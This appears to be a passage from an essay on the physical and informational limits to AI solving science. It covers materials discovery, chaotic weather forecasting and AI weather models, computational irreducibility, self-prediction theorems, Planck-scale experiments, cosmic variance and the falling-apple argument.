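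A similar dispute arose in 2025 over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers asked it for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposed materials and measured 169 gigapascals. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the compound, a tantalum chromium oxide, had been in the literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data in its disordered form. The prediction was still reasonably accurate, but it is weak evidence that the system can find something new.

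Claims about overall productivity have held up less well. A widely cited MIT preprint reported that AI had raised the number of materials discovered at a large company by 44%, but in May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

Better software could recognise disorder and known compounds, so these failures are weak evidence of what an idealised AI could do. Testing would still take time. Kohli acknowledges that laboratories have to make and test the most promising GNoME candidates, and Duraisamy expects this stage to remain slow for both materials and drugs. If design takes half the time of a project, doing it instantly would only double the project's speed. Robots can shorten the rest by working around the clock and testing many samples at once, but a battery meant to last ten years may still fail in its eighth year because of a reaction that accelerated tests did not reveal.

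## Weather and other systems that resist prediction

Meteorologists know the equations that govern moving air, and a ten-day forecast takes only a modest amount of computing. Computers solve the equations approximately, much faster than the weather changes. Forecasts of daily weather still become useless after a week or two, largely because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere when the forecast begins.

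The atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences between two states grow exponentially until the states are no more alike than two random days from the same season. Better reasoning therefore cannot make up for missing data about the atmosphere's current state.

### What a longer forecast costs

Suppose that today's measurements have an error *e*₀, and that errors double every *d* days. After *t* days the error has grown to *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). If a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches *E*, it lasts for

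*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀) days.

Each additional *d* days of forecast requires halving *e*₀, which means measuring every quantity twice as precisely, or to one more bit.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that large computer models gave doubling times of two to four days. The table assumes that the doubling time is three days and that a forecast becomes useless when its temperatures are wrong by 8 °C.

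| Length of forecast | Largest error allowed at the start | Improvement over 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1 °C | none |
| 30 days | 0.008 °C | 128 times |
| 60 days | 0.000008 °C | 130,000 times |
| 90 days | 7 × 10⁻⁹ °C | 130 million times |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ °C | 5 × 10³⁵ times |

Making the measurements ten times as precise extends the forecast by only ten days. The last row is physically meaningless, because the random motion of molecules makes the temperature of a cubic metre of air fluctuate by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ °C. An error of that size would grow to 8 °C in less than four months.

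The same formula gives a much longer prediction horizon when errors grow slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but that errors in them take about ten million years to grow tenfold. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years, but astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

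### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small atmospheric motions grow much faster than errors in large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) contrasts an error doubling time of about five days in early models of the large-scale circulation with a few minutes for structures like thunderstorms. Errors in small eddies spread to clouds, and from clouds to whole weather systems. If errors of every size doubled at the same rate, better instruments could keep extending the forecast, at least until they reached the molecular limit. Lorenz concluded instead that forecasts have a finite horizon, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

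Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains this with a simple sum. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect and the model forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. If this continued forever, the forecast would last

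7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Air's viscosity smooths out motions smaller than about a millimetre, so the halvings would end after about 23, when each one would add less than a tenth of a second. The factor of one half is only an illustration, but any factor below one gives a finite total. The standard theory of turbulence suggests about 0.63, which would put the limit at 19 days.

In the 1975 paper, Lorenz described the same process in degrees. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day, and after about a day they cause errors of about 1 °C in the large-scale weather. These large-scale errors then double every three days, just as initial errors of that size would. So a forecaster who measured large weather systems perfectly would gain only about a day over one whose measurements were wrong by 1 °C. Growth slows as errors approach the error of a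 random guess, and Lorenz put the absolute limit for day-to-day forecasts at "a few weeks".

Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere has such a limit. The sum stays finite only if small motions have enough energy. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a "5/3" energy spectrum, which gives small motions a relatively large share of the energy. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite horizon follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, and linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem. The 2026 proofs show that specially constructed flows can break down, but they do not establish how errors grow in ordinary weather.

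Detailed simulations mostly support a limit of two to three weeks on weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites experiments that compare two runs of the same model with almost identical starts. The differences between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Another study it cites found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

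Present forecasts fall short of that, so better data can still help. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large-scale weather may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales.

### How far ahead AI models forecast

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. They beat the best physics-based models on many measures and, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026).

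Meteorologists usually call a forecast skilful as long as the correlation between its predicted departures from normal weather and the actual departures stays above 0.6. By this standard, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that its own AI model was skilful for 9.1 days and Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 9.3. Both periods are well short of Lorenz's horizon, so these results do not test that limit.

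Neural network forecasts refute an older claim that predicting the weather from data alone was impossible because it would take an estimated 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, so the estimate was a poor guide to what they could do.

On 4 December 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts announced a model that makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). Forecasts at this range normally give the chance of an unusually warm or wet week, which may be predictable even when the weather on a particular day is not.

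### Fitting the start to the future

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, of the University of Washington, used past weather to test whether the two-week limit is real. They started Google DeepMind's model GraphCast from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given date and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times.

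Adjusting the starting conditions cut the average error at day ten by 86% for 732 start times in 2020, and reduced the error every time. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. In a subset of 61 cases adjusted over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed skilful for 27.5 days on average. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least that long, and that small errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

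The method requires data on the future weather, so this was not forecasting. The result also does not directly contradict Lorenz, who claimed that nearby states diverge. One well-chosen starting state can lead to the right weather a month later even if almost every state close to it leads to different weather.

Such a start would be hard to find by measurement, because small differences grow quickly in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from slightly different starts, the differences doubled about once a day from day 3. At that rate, a difference would have grown more than 100 million times by day 30. The adjustments to the start had to be so fine that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, was adequate only up to 14 days.

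The adjusted starts may also have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim used them in Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) makes this explanation more likely. In this follow-up, they left the start alone and adjusted the model separately for each forecast. A correction of 90,112 numbers, about 0.25% as many as GraphCast contains, again cut the error at day ten by 86%. A correction of only 1,536 numbers cut it by 71%. Since changing the model worked as well as changing the start, the earlier success is weak evidence that the original starts were wrong.

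They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The average improvement in GraphCast from the new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the correction therefore seems to be real, although the two models may share errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is more predictable or only that they fitted the model to a known answer.

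### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2023) give another reason to be cautious about using AI models to test Lorenz's limit. They ran Pangu-Weather and a physics-based model from pairs of starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The tiny differences grew very fast at first in the physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but grew slowly in Pangu-Weather, which showed no sign of this "butterfly effect".

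The finding has held up in other models. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested several and found none that reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early error growth, but it came from numerical noise. Chen and colleagues examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and reported that these also have trouble reproducing the early growth of small errors. Their evidence is more limited because it comes from one start date. In three of the models, the small-scale differences were already near their maximum at the first step, so there was little growth left to observe.

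Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained AI models on a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce the butterfly effect but predicted those variables well. Models trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The AI seems to learn the average effect of small motions without the errors that come with simulating each one.

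Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that advances 24 hours at a time is skilful for 9.3 days, while the errors of the version that advances one hour at a time grow rapidly, and it is skilful for only two days. Part of that drop may occur simply because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to make mistakes.

A model can therefore forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect, and the omission may even help. But forecasts from such a model cannot establish that the real atmosphere lacks the effect. GraphCast's month-long forecasts would be stronger evidence if a model that reproduces rapid error growth could match them.

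### Is a superintelligence omniscient?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay from the research group AI Impacts, applies chaos theory to AI in general. It considers a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but must still obey the laws of physics. Its instruments have finite precision, and thermal and quantum effects add uncertainty that no instrument can remove. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty eventually grows until it ruins any detailed forecast. More intelligence then brings diminishing returns, because each tenfold improvement in the precision of the data extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time.

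Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos could limit an AI's power to manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so some human behaviour may be unpredictable in principle. But Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different actions. Manipulation also may not require precise forecasts. Advertisers succeed by knowing how people respond on average, and a con artist can adjust to each reply.

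The general argument is sound for detailed forecasts, but there are three ways to manage without them. The first is to predict statistics. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but records show how often it rains there in July. Palmer describes how forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to estimate the chance of extreme weather, so that aid agencies can send supplies before a disaster. Lorenz similarly distinguished forecasting the weather from predicting how its statistics would change if carbon dioxide doubled.

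The statistics of a chaotic system can be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems change their typical behaviour unpredictably, or settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Lorenz suggested that the climate might similarly switch between glacial and warmer states without any outside cause.

Controlling a chaotic system is often easier than predicting it. If errors double every three days, they double about 122 times in a year, so a one-year forecast needs about 122 extra bits of precision for each quantity at the start. Someone who can measure and correct the system every three days needs only about one new bit per quantity each time. The total is the same, but the bits are collected gradually, as in a search that can check an answer piece by piece. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed corrections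 can keep a chaotic system on a regular path. This requires a way to push the system as well as measure it, and nobody knows how to do that for the world's weather.

Another option may be to change the goal. To avoid flooding, a city can build drains for the worst storm expected in a century, without knowing when it will come. But none of these substitutes answers the original question. Even the idealised AI cannot solve the study of weather if the field includes predicting the path of every hurricane a year ahead, though chaos may be no obstacle if the field includes only estimating the risk of hurricanes on each coast.

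### Computational irreducibility

Some systems are hard to predict even when their starting state is known perfectly, because the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Wolfram calls these systems *computationally irreducible*. He bases the idea on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that most complex natural processes perform computations as sophisticated as any that a person or an AI could use to predict them. An AI therefore cannot expect to find the outcome without working through the steps, and Wolfram concludes that AI will never completely solve science.

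The essay tests this with small neural networks. One was trained on part of a smooth curve, such as the motion of a weight on a spring, and had to continue it. It reproduced the part it had seen but failed beyond that, and neither longer training nor a larger network fixed this.

A harder test used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change colour according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A network with about 800,000 parameters was trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, then predicted the next 64 steps. Its predictions were usually right where the pattern was simple, but matched only the rough outline where the pattern was complicated.

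These experiments show the limits of particular networks that learn from examples. They provide little evidence about an idealised AI, which could infer the rule and apply it. Wolfram accepts that an AI that could run the rule would predict everything correctly, and that a network trained on suitable functions would continue the curve. In the automaton test, running the rule means updating 4,096 cells, which takes an ordinary computer a few microseconds.

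Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but a computer can often take those steps much faster than nature does. It is a serious obstacle only when a process has more steps than the available computers can run. Wolfram's principle is a broad hypothesis, although theorems support it for some systems. Undecidability, for instance, rules out a general shortcut for predicting the long-term behaviour of any system that can run arbitrary programs. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that any method of using many processors to predict the cellular automaton Rule 110 dramatically faster would speed up every problem in P just as much. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

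The main objection is that many useful questions have shortcuts even when the full process does not. The molecules in a litre of air collide about 10³² times a second, far too often for any computer to track, but a one-line formula gives the air's pressure from its temperature and density. Wolfram calls such cases "pockets of computational reducibility" and says that every irreducible system has infinitely many. He expects AI to help find more of them, but replies that scientists cannot always choose their questions, because some arise from nature.

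That reply is reasonable, and it rules out solving science in the sense of answering every possible question. But it does not show that AI cannot solve a given field. To show that, someone would have to establish that the field's important questions have no shortcut and that running the process would take more time, computation or energy than is available, which is far more than Wolfram tries to show in his essay.

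### A machine that predicts its own answer

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work, and can calculate the entire future. Chaos makes that knowledge practically impossible to obtain. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved that even with perfect knowledge, Laplace's intellect would fail at some predictions if it were part of the universe it was predicting.

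In the version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) considers all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* has a setup, such as the question someone asks it, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The setup and the answer are both physical events, so the history of the universe determines them. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does it have this value?"

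Wolpert's theorem states that no such device can infer everything. The question "Will your answer to this question be no?" is enough to prove it. If the device answers yes, it is wrong because it did not answer no. If it answers no, it is wrong because the correct answer was yes. The argument has the same form as Turing's proof about whether programs halt.

The theorem holds regardless of chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the device, even in a universe with finitely many possible histories. It also applies to observation, memory and control. Adding a second machine to answer the questions the first cannot answer does not help, because the two together form a larger device that also has questions it cannot answer. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other.

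But the theorem implies very little about any one field. It shows that there is a question a given device must get wrong, but a different device may be able to answer it. For example, a separate observer can often predict what a computer will print. The proof does not rule out an AI that predicts every chemical reaction or every eclipse, provided the outcomes do not depend on the AI's predictions.

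Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the physicist Philippe Binder's suggestion that physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". His suggestion goes further than the proof, which concerns particular facts about a universe. A device could be programmed with every law of physics and still be unable to predict its own answer. Aaronson told the magazine that such a limit "always seemed pretty obvious", though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

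A problem like the one in the theorem arises in practice when a forecast changes what it predicts. If a traffic service announces that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it. Forecasters can often allow for this by finding a prediction that will still be true after people react to it. They cannot do this if someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever they announce.

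## Fundamental physics and cosmology: experiments that need energy or waiting

Physicists don't yet have the equations for gravity at the smallest scales, whereas weather forecasters know their equations but lack data on the atmosphere's starting state. General relativity describes gravity, quantum mechanics describes the other forces, and the two conflict over, for example, what happens to information that falls into a black hole. To solve this part of physics, physicists have to write down theories that agree with everything already known, then find out which of them describes the real world. Writing the theories mostly takes computation, but testing them takes experiments, some of which might need a galaxy's energy or a wait of centuries.

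### Fifty unpublished problems

The best evidence on how well AI handles theoretical calculations is a test of 50 unpublished problems that Suvrat Raju helped to organise, described in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked specialists for the hardest problems they could offer, with answers that are easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Contributors often adapted a problem from one of their recent papers. One such problem was to redo, in four dimensions, a published calculation about black holes in five. Raju, who co-wrote the original paper, needed about a day to solve it. The researchers gave the quantities in each problem specific values so that a computer could mark the answers.

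Each AI agent worked from a single prompt, usually with a limit of eight hours, and could write and run its own programs. The researchers tested every agent once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

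Astra appeared to score nearly 90% until the specialists corrected mistakes in their own solutions that its answers had exposed. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Raju's account that these were subtle errors deep in the calculations. Checking only the disagreements could inflate a model's score, since a mistake it shared with a specialist would count as correct. But two solvers rarely reach the same wrong number unless both rely on the same faulty paper.

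Other physics tests have had the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), experts reviewed six widely used tests and found that most of the apparent errors they examined came from wrong reference answers, unclear questions or faulty marking. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61% to 87% on one test of condensed matter physics.

Many of Raju's problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, yet most agents did almost as well without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. They caution that each agent ran only once, so luck may have affected the results, and that some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so answers may have leaked. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends an existing result with known techniques.

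The only problem Astra missed with web search was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either. Working backwards from data to a law is closer to what a theorist does, but this is only one problem, and its solution depended partly on a play on words.

Whole research projects are a harder test. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) contains 56 tasks based on physicists' own research, in which an agent must review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. Reviewers found that the leading agents failed mainly because they lacked rigour and expert intuition, and seldom because they lacked knowledge. Chandra and colleagues likewise say that current agents are poor at choosing problems and rarely switch to a better question when the first proves too hard.

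The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed disagree about how long this will last. According to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard expects AI to take most of the creative steps and write whole papers by summer 2027. Daniel Harlow of MIT points out that no machine can certify a theory of quantum gravity, because nobody knows what rules to check it by. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the field has plenty of ideas but too few experiments.

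Karch's point applies even to the most impressive AI result in physics so far. In October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a 1,147-page proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically sound in four dimensions. Physicists had assumed this for decades, so the proof changed little for them. Quantum gravity already has several candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but Farmer notes that physicists have no experimental evidence to choose between them.

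### Scaling up the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at the *Planck energy*, which they calculate from the speed of light *c*, the gravitational constant *G* and the reduced Planck constant *ħ*:

√(*ħc*⁵/*G*) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts.

Reaching the Planck energy would take about two billion joules, roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol, in a single collision between two particles. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in the world, has a design energy of 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts per collision. The Planck energy is about 870 trillion times higher.

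Magnets keep the LHC's protons on a circular path 27 kilometres around. The more energy a proton has, the less a given magnet bends its path, so the ring has to grow in proportion to the energy if the magnetic field stays the same. A ring that could reach the Planck energy would be about 2,500 light-years around, and each proton would take about 2,500 years to complete a lap.

Even that ring would not work, because charged particles radiate when their path curves. At a fixed magnetic field, the energy they lose per lap grows with the cube of their energy. An LHC proton loses only about a billionth of its energy on each lap. Reaching 30,000 times that proton's energy, which is still far below the Planck energy, would take a ring about 800,000 kilometres around with the same magnets, and a proton in it would radiate fast enough to use up all its energy within about one lap.

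A straight accelerator avoids this loss. In 2007 physicists in California used a plasma to accelerate electrons with a field of about 50 billion volts per metre, over less than a metre. If engineers could sustain such a field indefinitely, they would need two accelerators pointing at each other, each about 13 light-years long.

Stronger fields would make the machine smaller. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, calculates that with the strongest fields ordinary atoms can withstand, its width would still be several thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An electric accelerator of any design would have to be more than ten times as long as the Sun's radius, because the stronger electric field needed in a shorter one would create electrons and positrons out of empty space.

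Concentrating so much energy might also make the accelerator collapse into a black hole. For a machine whose fields fill a sphere, Lacki cites a limit of about a tenth of the Planck energy, though a thin tube might exceed this limit. Some physicists have argued that physical laws make it impossible for any accelerator to reach the Planck energy. Lacki replies that exploding stars throw out matter so fast that a particle accelerated inside it could reach the Planck energy as seen from outside. The question remains open, so even a galaxy's resources might not be enough to build an accelerator that reaches the Planck energy.

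### What a galaxy's energy could buy

An accelerator also has to produce enough collisions of the right type. Particles colliding at the Planck energy would rarely interact in a way that reveals quantum gravity, because the effective target for such an interaction is only about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres. Protons present a much larger target for ordinary collisions, so these would outnumber the useful ones by about 10⁴¹ to one and waste almost all the energy. Lacki estimates that a single useful proton collision would take at least 10⁴⁹ joules, about the energy contained in the mass of 70 Suns.

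Particles that interact more weakly waste less energy. The table shows how long a Type II civilisation (10²⁶ watts) and a Type III civilisation (10³⁶ watts) would take to supply Lacki's minimum energies if they used their power for nothing else.

| Colliding particles | Least energy for one useful collision | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two protons | 10⁴⁹ joules | 3 × 10¹⁵ years | 320,000 years |
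| Two photons | 10⁴⁴ joules | 32 billion years | 3 years |
| Two neutrinos | 4 × 10³⁸ joules | 130,000 years | 7 minutes |

A civilisation with the energy output of a star could therefore power a neutrino collider but not a proton collider. Physicists would probably want thousands of useful collisions, which would multiply these times in proportion. They would also have to wait at least as long as light takes to cross the machine.

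A further difficulty for the neutrino collider is that neutrinos have no electric charge, so electric and magnetic fields cannot accelerate them. They would have to come from the decay of charged particles that already had enough energy. Fast particles decay more slowly as seen by an observer at rest. By Lacki's figures, a pion (a common source of neutrinos) at the Planck energy would travel about 72,000 light-years before decaying. Other particles decay much sooner, but that leaves less time to accelerate them.

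The 10⁴⁹ joules needed for one useful proton collision at the Planck scale could instead power an exhaustive search of 211 bits at the Landauer limit at 300 K, with a million erasures for each candidate. Astra's attempts at all 50 physics problems with web search cost $116. Energy limits direct experiments at the Planck scale long before it limits the calculations that AI systems do today.

### Tests that need less energy

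Physicists may be able to test quantum gravity without a Planck-energy collider if one of its tiny effects can build up until it is measurable. In some theories, higher-energy light travels very slightly more slowly. If a photon's speed falls by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy, a photon of 31 billion electronvolts would be slower by 2.5 parts in 10¹⁸ and would arrive more than half a second late after travelling for seven billion years.

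In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of this energy from an explosion that far away, less than a second after the burst began. The detection made a delay of this size unlikely, and later observations have set stricter limits. The explosion supplied the energy and the distance, so experimenters didn't have to. But the test can only rule out theories that predict such a delay, and many theories of quantum gravity do not.

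Another proposed experiment would need only a laboratory. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, suggested putting two tiny objects side by side, each in a quantum combination of two positions. If their gravity alone created quantum correlations between them, that would be strong evidence that gravity is quantum. Nobody has managed this yet, because almost any stray disturbance would destroy the effect. A success would not distinguish between several theories of quantum gravity, since they predict the same behavior at such low energies.

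These tests make the energy requirement less certain than the size of a Planck collider suggests. An idealised AI might find a theory with an unexpected consequence that existing instruments could measure, but the correct theory may not have such a consequence.

### Waiting, or building a bigger detector

Long waits limit what astronomers can learn about individual objects. An echo from a radio signal sent to the centre of the Milky Way, about 26,000 light-years away, would take about 52,000 years to return. For many questions, though, astronomers can study many objects instead. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, but astronomers have worked out how such stars age by comparing star clusters of different ages.

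Physicists use the same approach to look for *proton decay*. Many theories that unite the forces other than gravity predict that protons eventually fall apart, at a rate that depends on energies around a trillion times those of the LHC. If the average lifetime is *τ* years, a detector containing *N* protons should see about

*N* × *t* / *τ*

decays in *t* years. Twice as many protons halve the wait.

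The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan watches a tank of very pure water for flashes of light from decaying protons. The 22,500 tonnes that it mainly uses for this search contain about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. It has found no decay, which implies a proton lifetime of more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for one of the most likely types of decay. If the true lifetime is 10³⁵ years, one proton in this water should decay about every 13 years. In a cube of water 150 metres on each side, about one should decay every month.

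A larger detector also picks up more false signals, because neutrinos from the atmosphere sometimes produce flashes that look like proton decay. If protons never decay, no detector can prove it, because a longer search can only raise the lower limit on their lifetime.

Supernova data are harder to collect because physicists have to wait for a nearby star to explode. When a massive star collapses, most of the energy released escapes as neutrinos, which carry information from the star's core. In 1987, detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos from a supernova in a small neighbouring galaxy. The Super-Kamiokande detector would now catch several thousand from a similar explosion near the middle of the Milky Way, but astronomers expect only about two such collapses per century in our galaxy. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 18%, and a research group would have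 to plan for 150 years of observation to be 95% sure of seeing one.

Looking further away would shorten the wait, because astronomers see one or two such supernovae a year within about 30 million light-years. But that is a thousand times further than a supernova in the Milky Way, so the neutrinos would be spread a million times more thinly. Catching thousands of them would take a detector a million times larger than Super-Kamiokande, with tens of cubic kilometres of water. This would be a huge project, though a small one for a Type I civilisation. The intrinsic time of the supernova problem is therefore much shorter than the wait for a star to explode in the Milky Way, which today's detectors depend on.

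### Only one sky

Cosmologists cannot study many examples of a universe, because they can observe only one. They learn about its early history from the *cosmic microwave background*, light that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The temperature of this light varies by about one part in 100,000 across the sky.

Cosmologists analyse these variations as a sum of wave patterns, each labelled with a whole number *l*. The features of a pattern are about 180°/*l* across, and each *l* has 2*l* + 1 independent patterns. Random fluctuations in the early universe set the strength *a* of each pattern, so a theory can predict the average of *a*², which cosmologists call *C*, but not *a* itself. They estimate *C* by averaging the squares of the 2*l* + 1 measured strengths.

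The theory normally assumes that *a* follows a bell curve centred on zero. In that case *a*² has an average of *C*, and *a*⁴ has an average of 3*C*². The variance of *a*² is then 3*C*² − *C*² = 2*C*². Averaging 2*l* + 1 independent values reduces the variance to 2*C*²/(2*l* + 1). Its square root, divided by *C*, gives the typical error as a fraction of the quantity itself:

√(2/(2*l* + 1)).

This error is called *cosmic variance*. It would remain even if the instruments were perfect.

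| *l* | Approximate size of features | Independent patterns | Smallest typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

For the largest patterns, those with *l* = 2, satellites have measured an average only about a fifth of what the standard theory predicts. With five random values, a result that low should occur by chance in about 4% of universes. It could be a coincidence or a sign of unknown physics, and measuring the same five numbers more precisely will not show which.

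Waiting helps very little. The sky will slowly change as light arrives from further away, but if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the radius of the region observable from Earth will grow by only about a third, after allowing for the expansion. Distant clusters of galaxies can partly make up for this because they scatter some of the background light towards the Earth, and its polarisation contains information about the sky as seen from the clusters. Maps of galaxies add more data. But the observable universe contains only a limited number of independent large patterns, so some uncertainty about them will always remain.

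Cosmic variance is much less of a problem for quantities that affect patterns of every size. There are about four million patterns up to *l* = 2,000. If a theory fixes how their strengths depend on *l*, a perfect map could give their overall level to within 0.07%. The idealised AI could therefore determine many properties of the universe very precisely, but not the average strength of its largest patterns.

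### Three frames of a falling apple

Most of these limits concern data that nobody has yet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a perfect reasoner would need far less data than people do. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might favor Newton's theory. He added that it might guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

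The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disagrees. Three frames can show that an apple speeds up as it falls, but not that masses attract each other. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires a mass about 10²⁵ times larger than anything in view, with its centre millions of metres away.

The camera also could not record two apples attracting each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, gravity alone would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a smaller distance because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze would push several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

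Yudkowsky is right that the laws of physics may take fewer bits to describe than even a little video. Suppose a program for general relativity takes 5,000 bits, which is only a guess. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain thousands of times more bits than the program.

Nearly all the bits in three frames of a falling apple describe its colour, the lighting and the background. If the camera can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, its height in each frame amounts to about 12 bits. Two of the heights determine the apple's position and velocity, and the third gives its acceleration, so the frames contain at most about 12 bits about gravity. They cannot show that the acceleration is constant, because any three heights are consistent with some constant acceleration.

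An ideal reasoner scores each theory by adding its length in bits to the number of bits needed to describe the data using it. Each bit saved doubles the theory's weight. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Both describe the webcam's frames no better than the rule that everything in view accelerates downwards equally. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to state than this rule, it gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the rule's weight.

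A single well-chosen measurement, such as that of Mercury's orbit, is much better evidence against Newton's theory than any amount of apple video. If the measurement has a typical error of one arcsecond per century, the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory fails to explain are 43 times the error. If errors follow a bell curve, a deviation of *d* times the typical error is e^(*d*²/2) times less likely than no deviation. That amounts to *d*²/(2 ln 2) bits of evidence against Newton's theory, or about 1,300 in this case.

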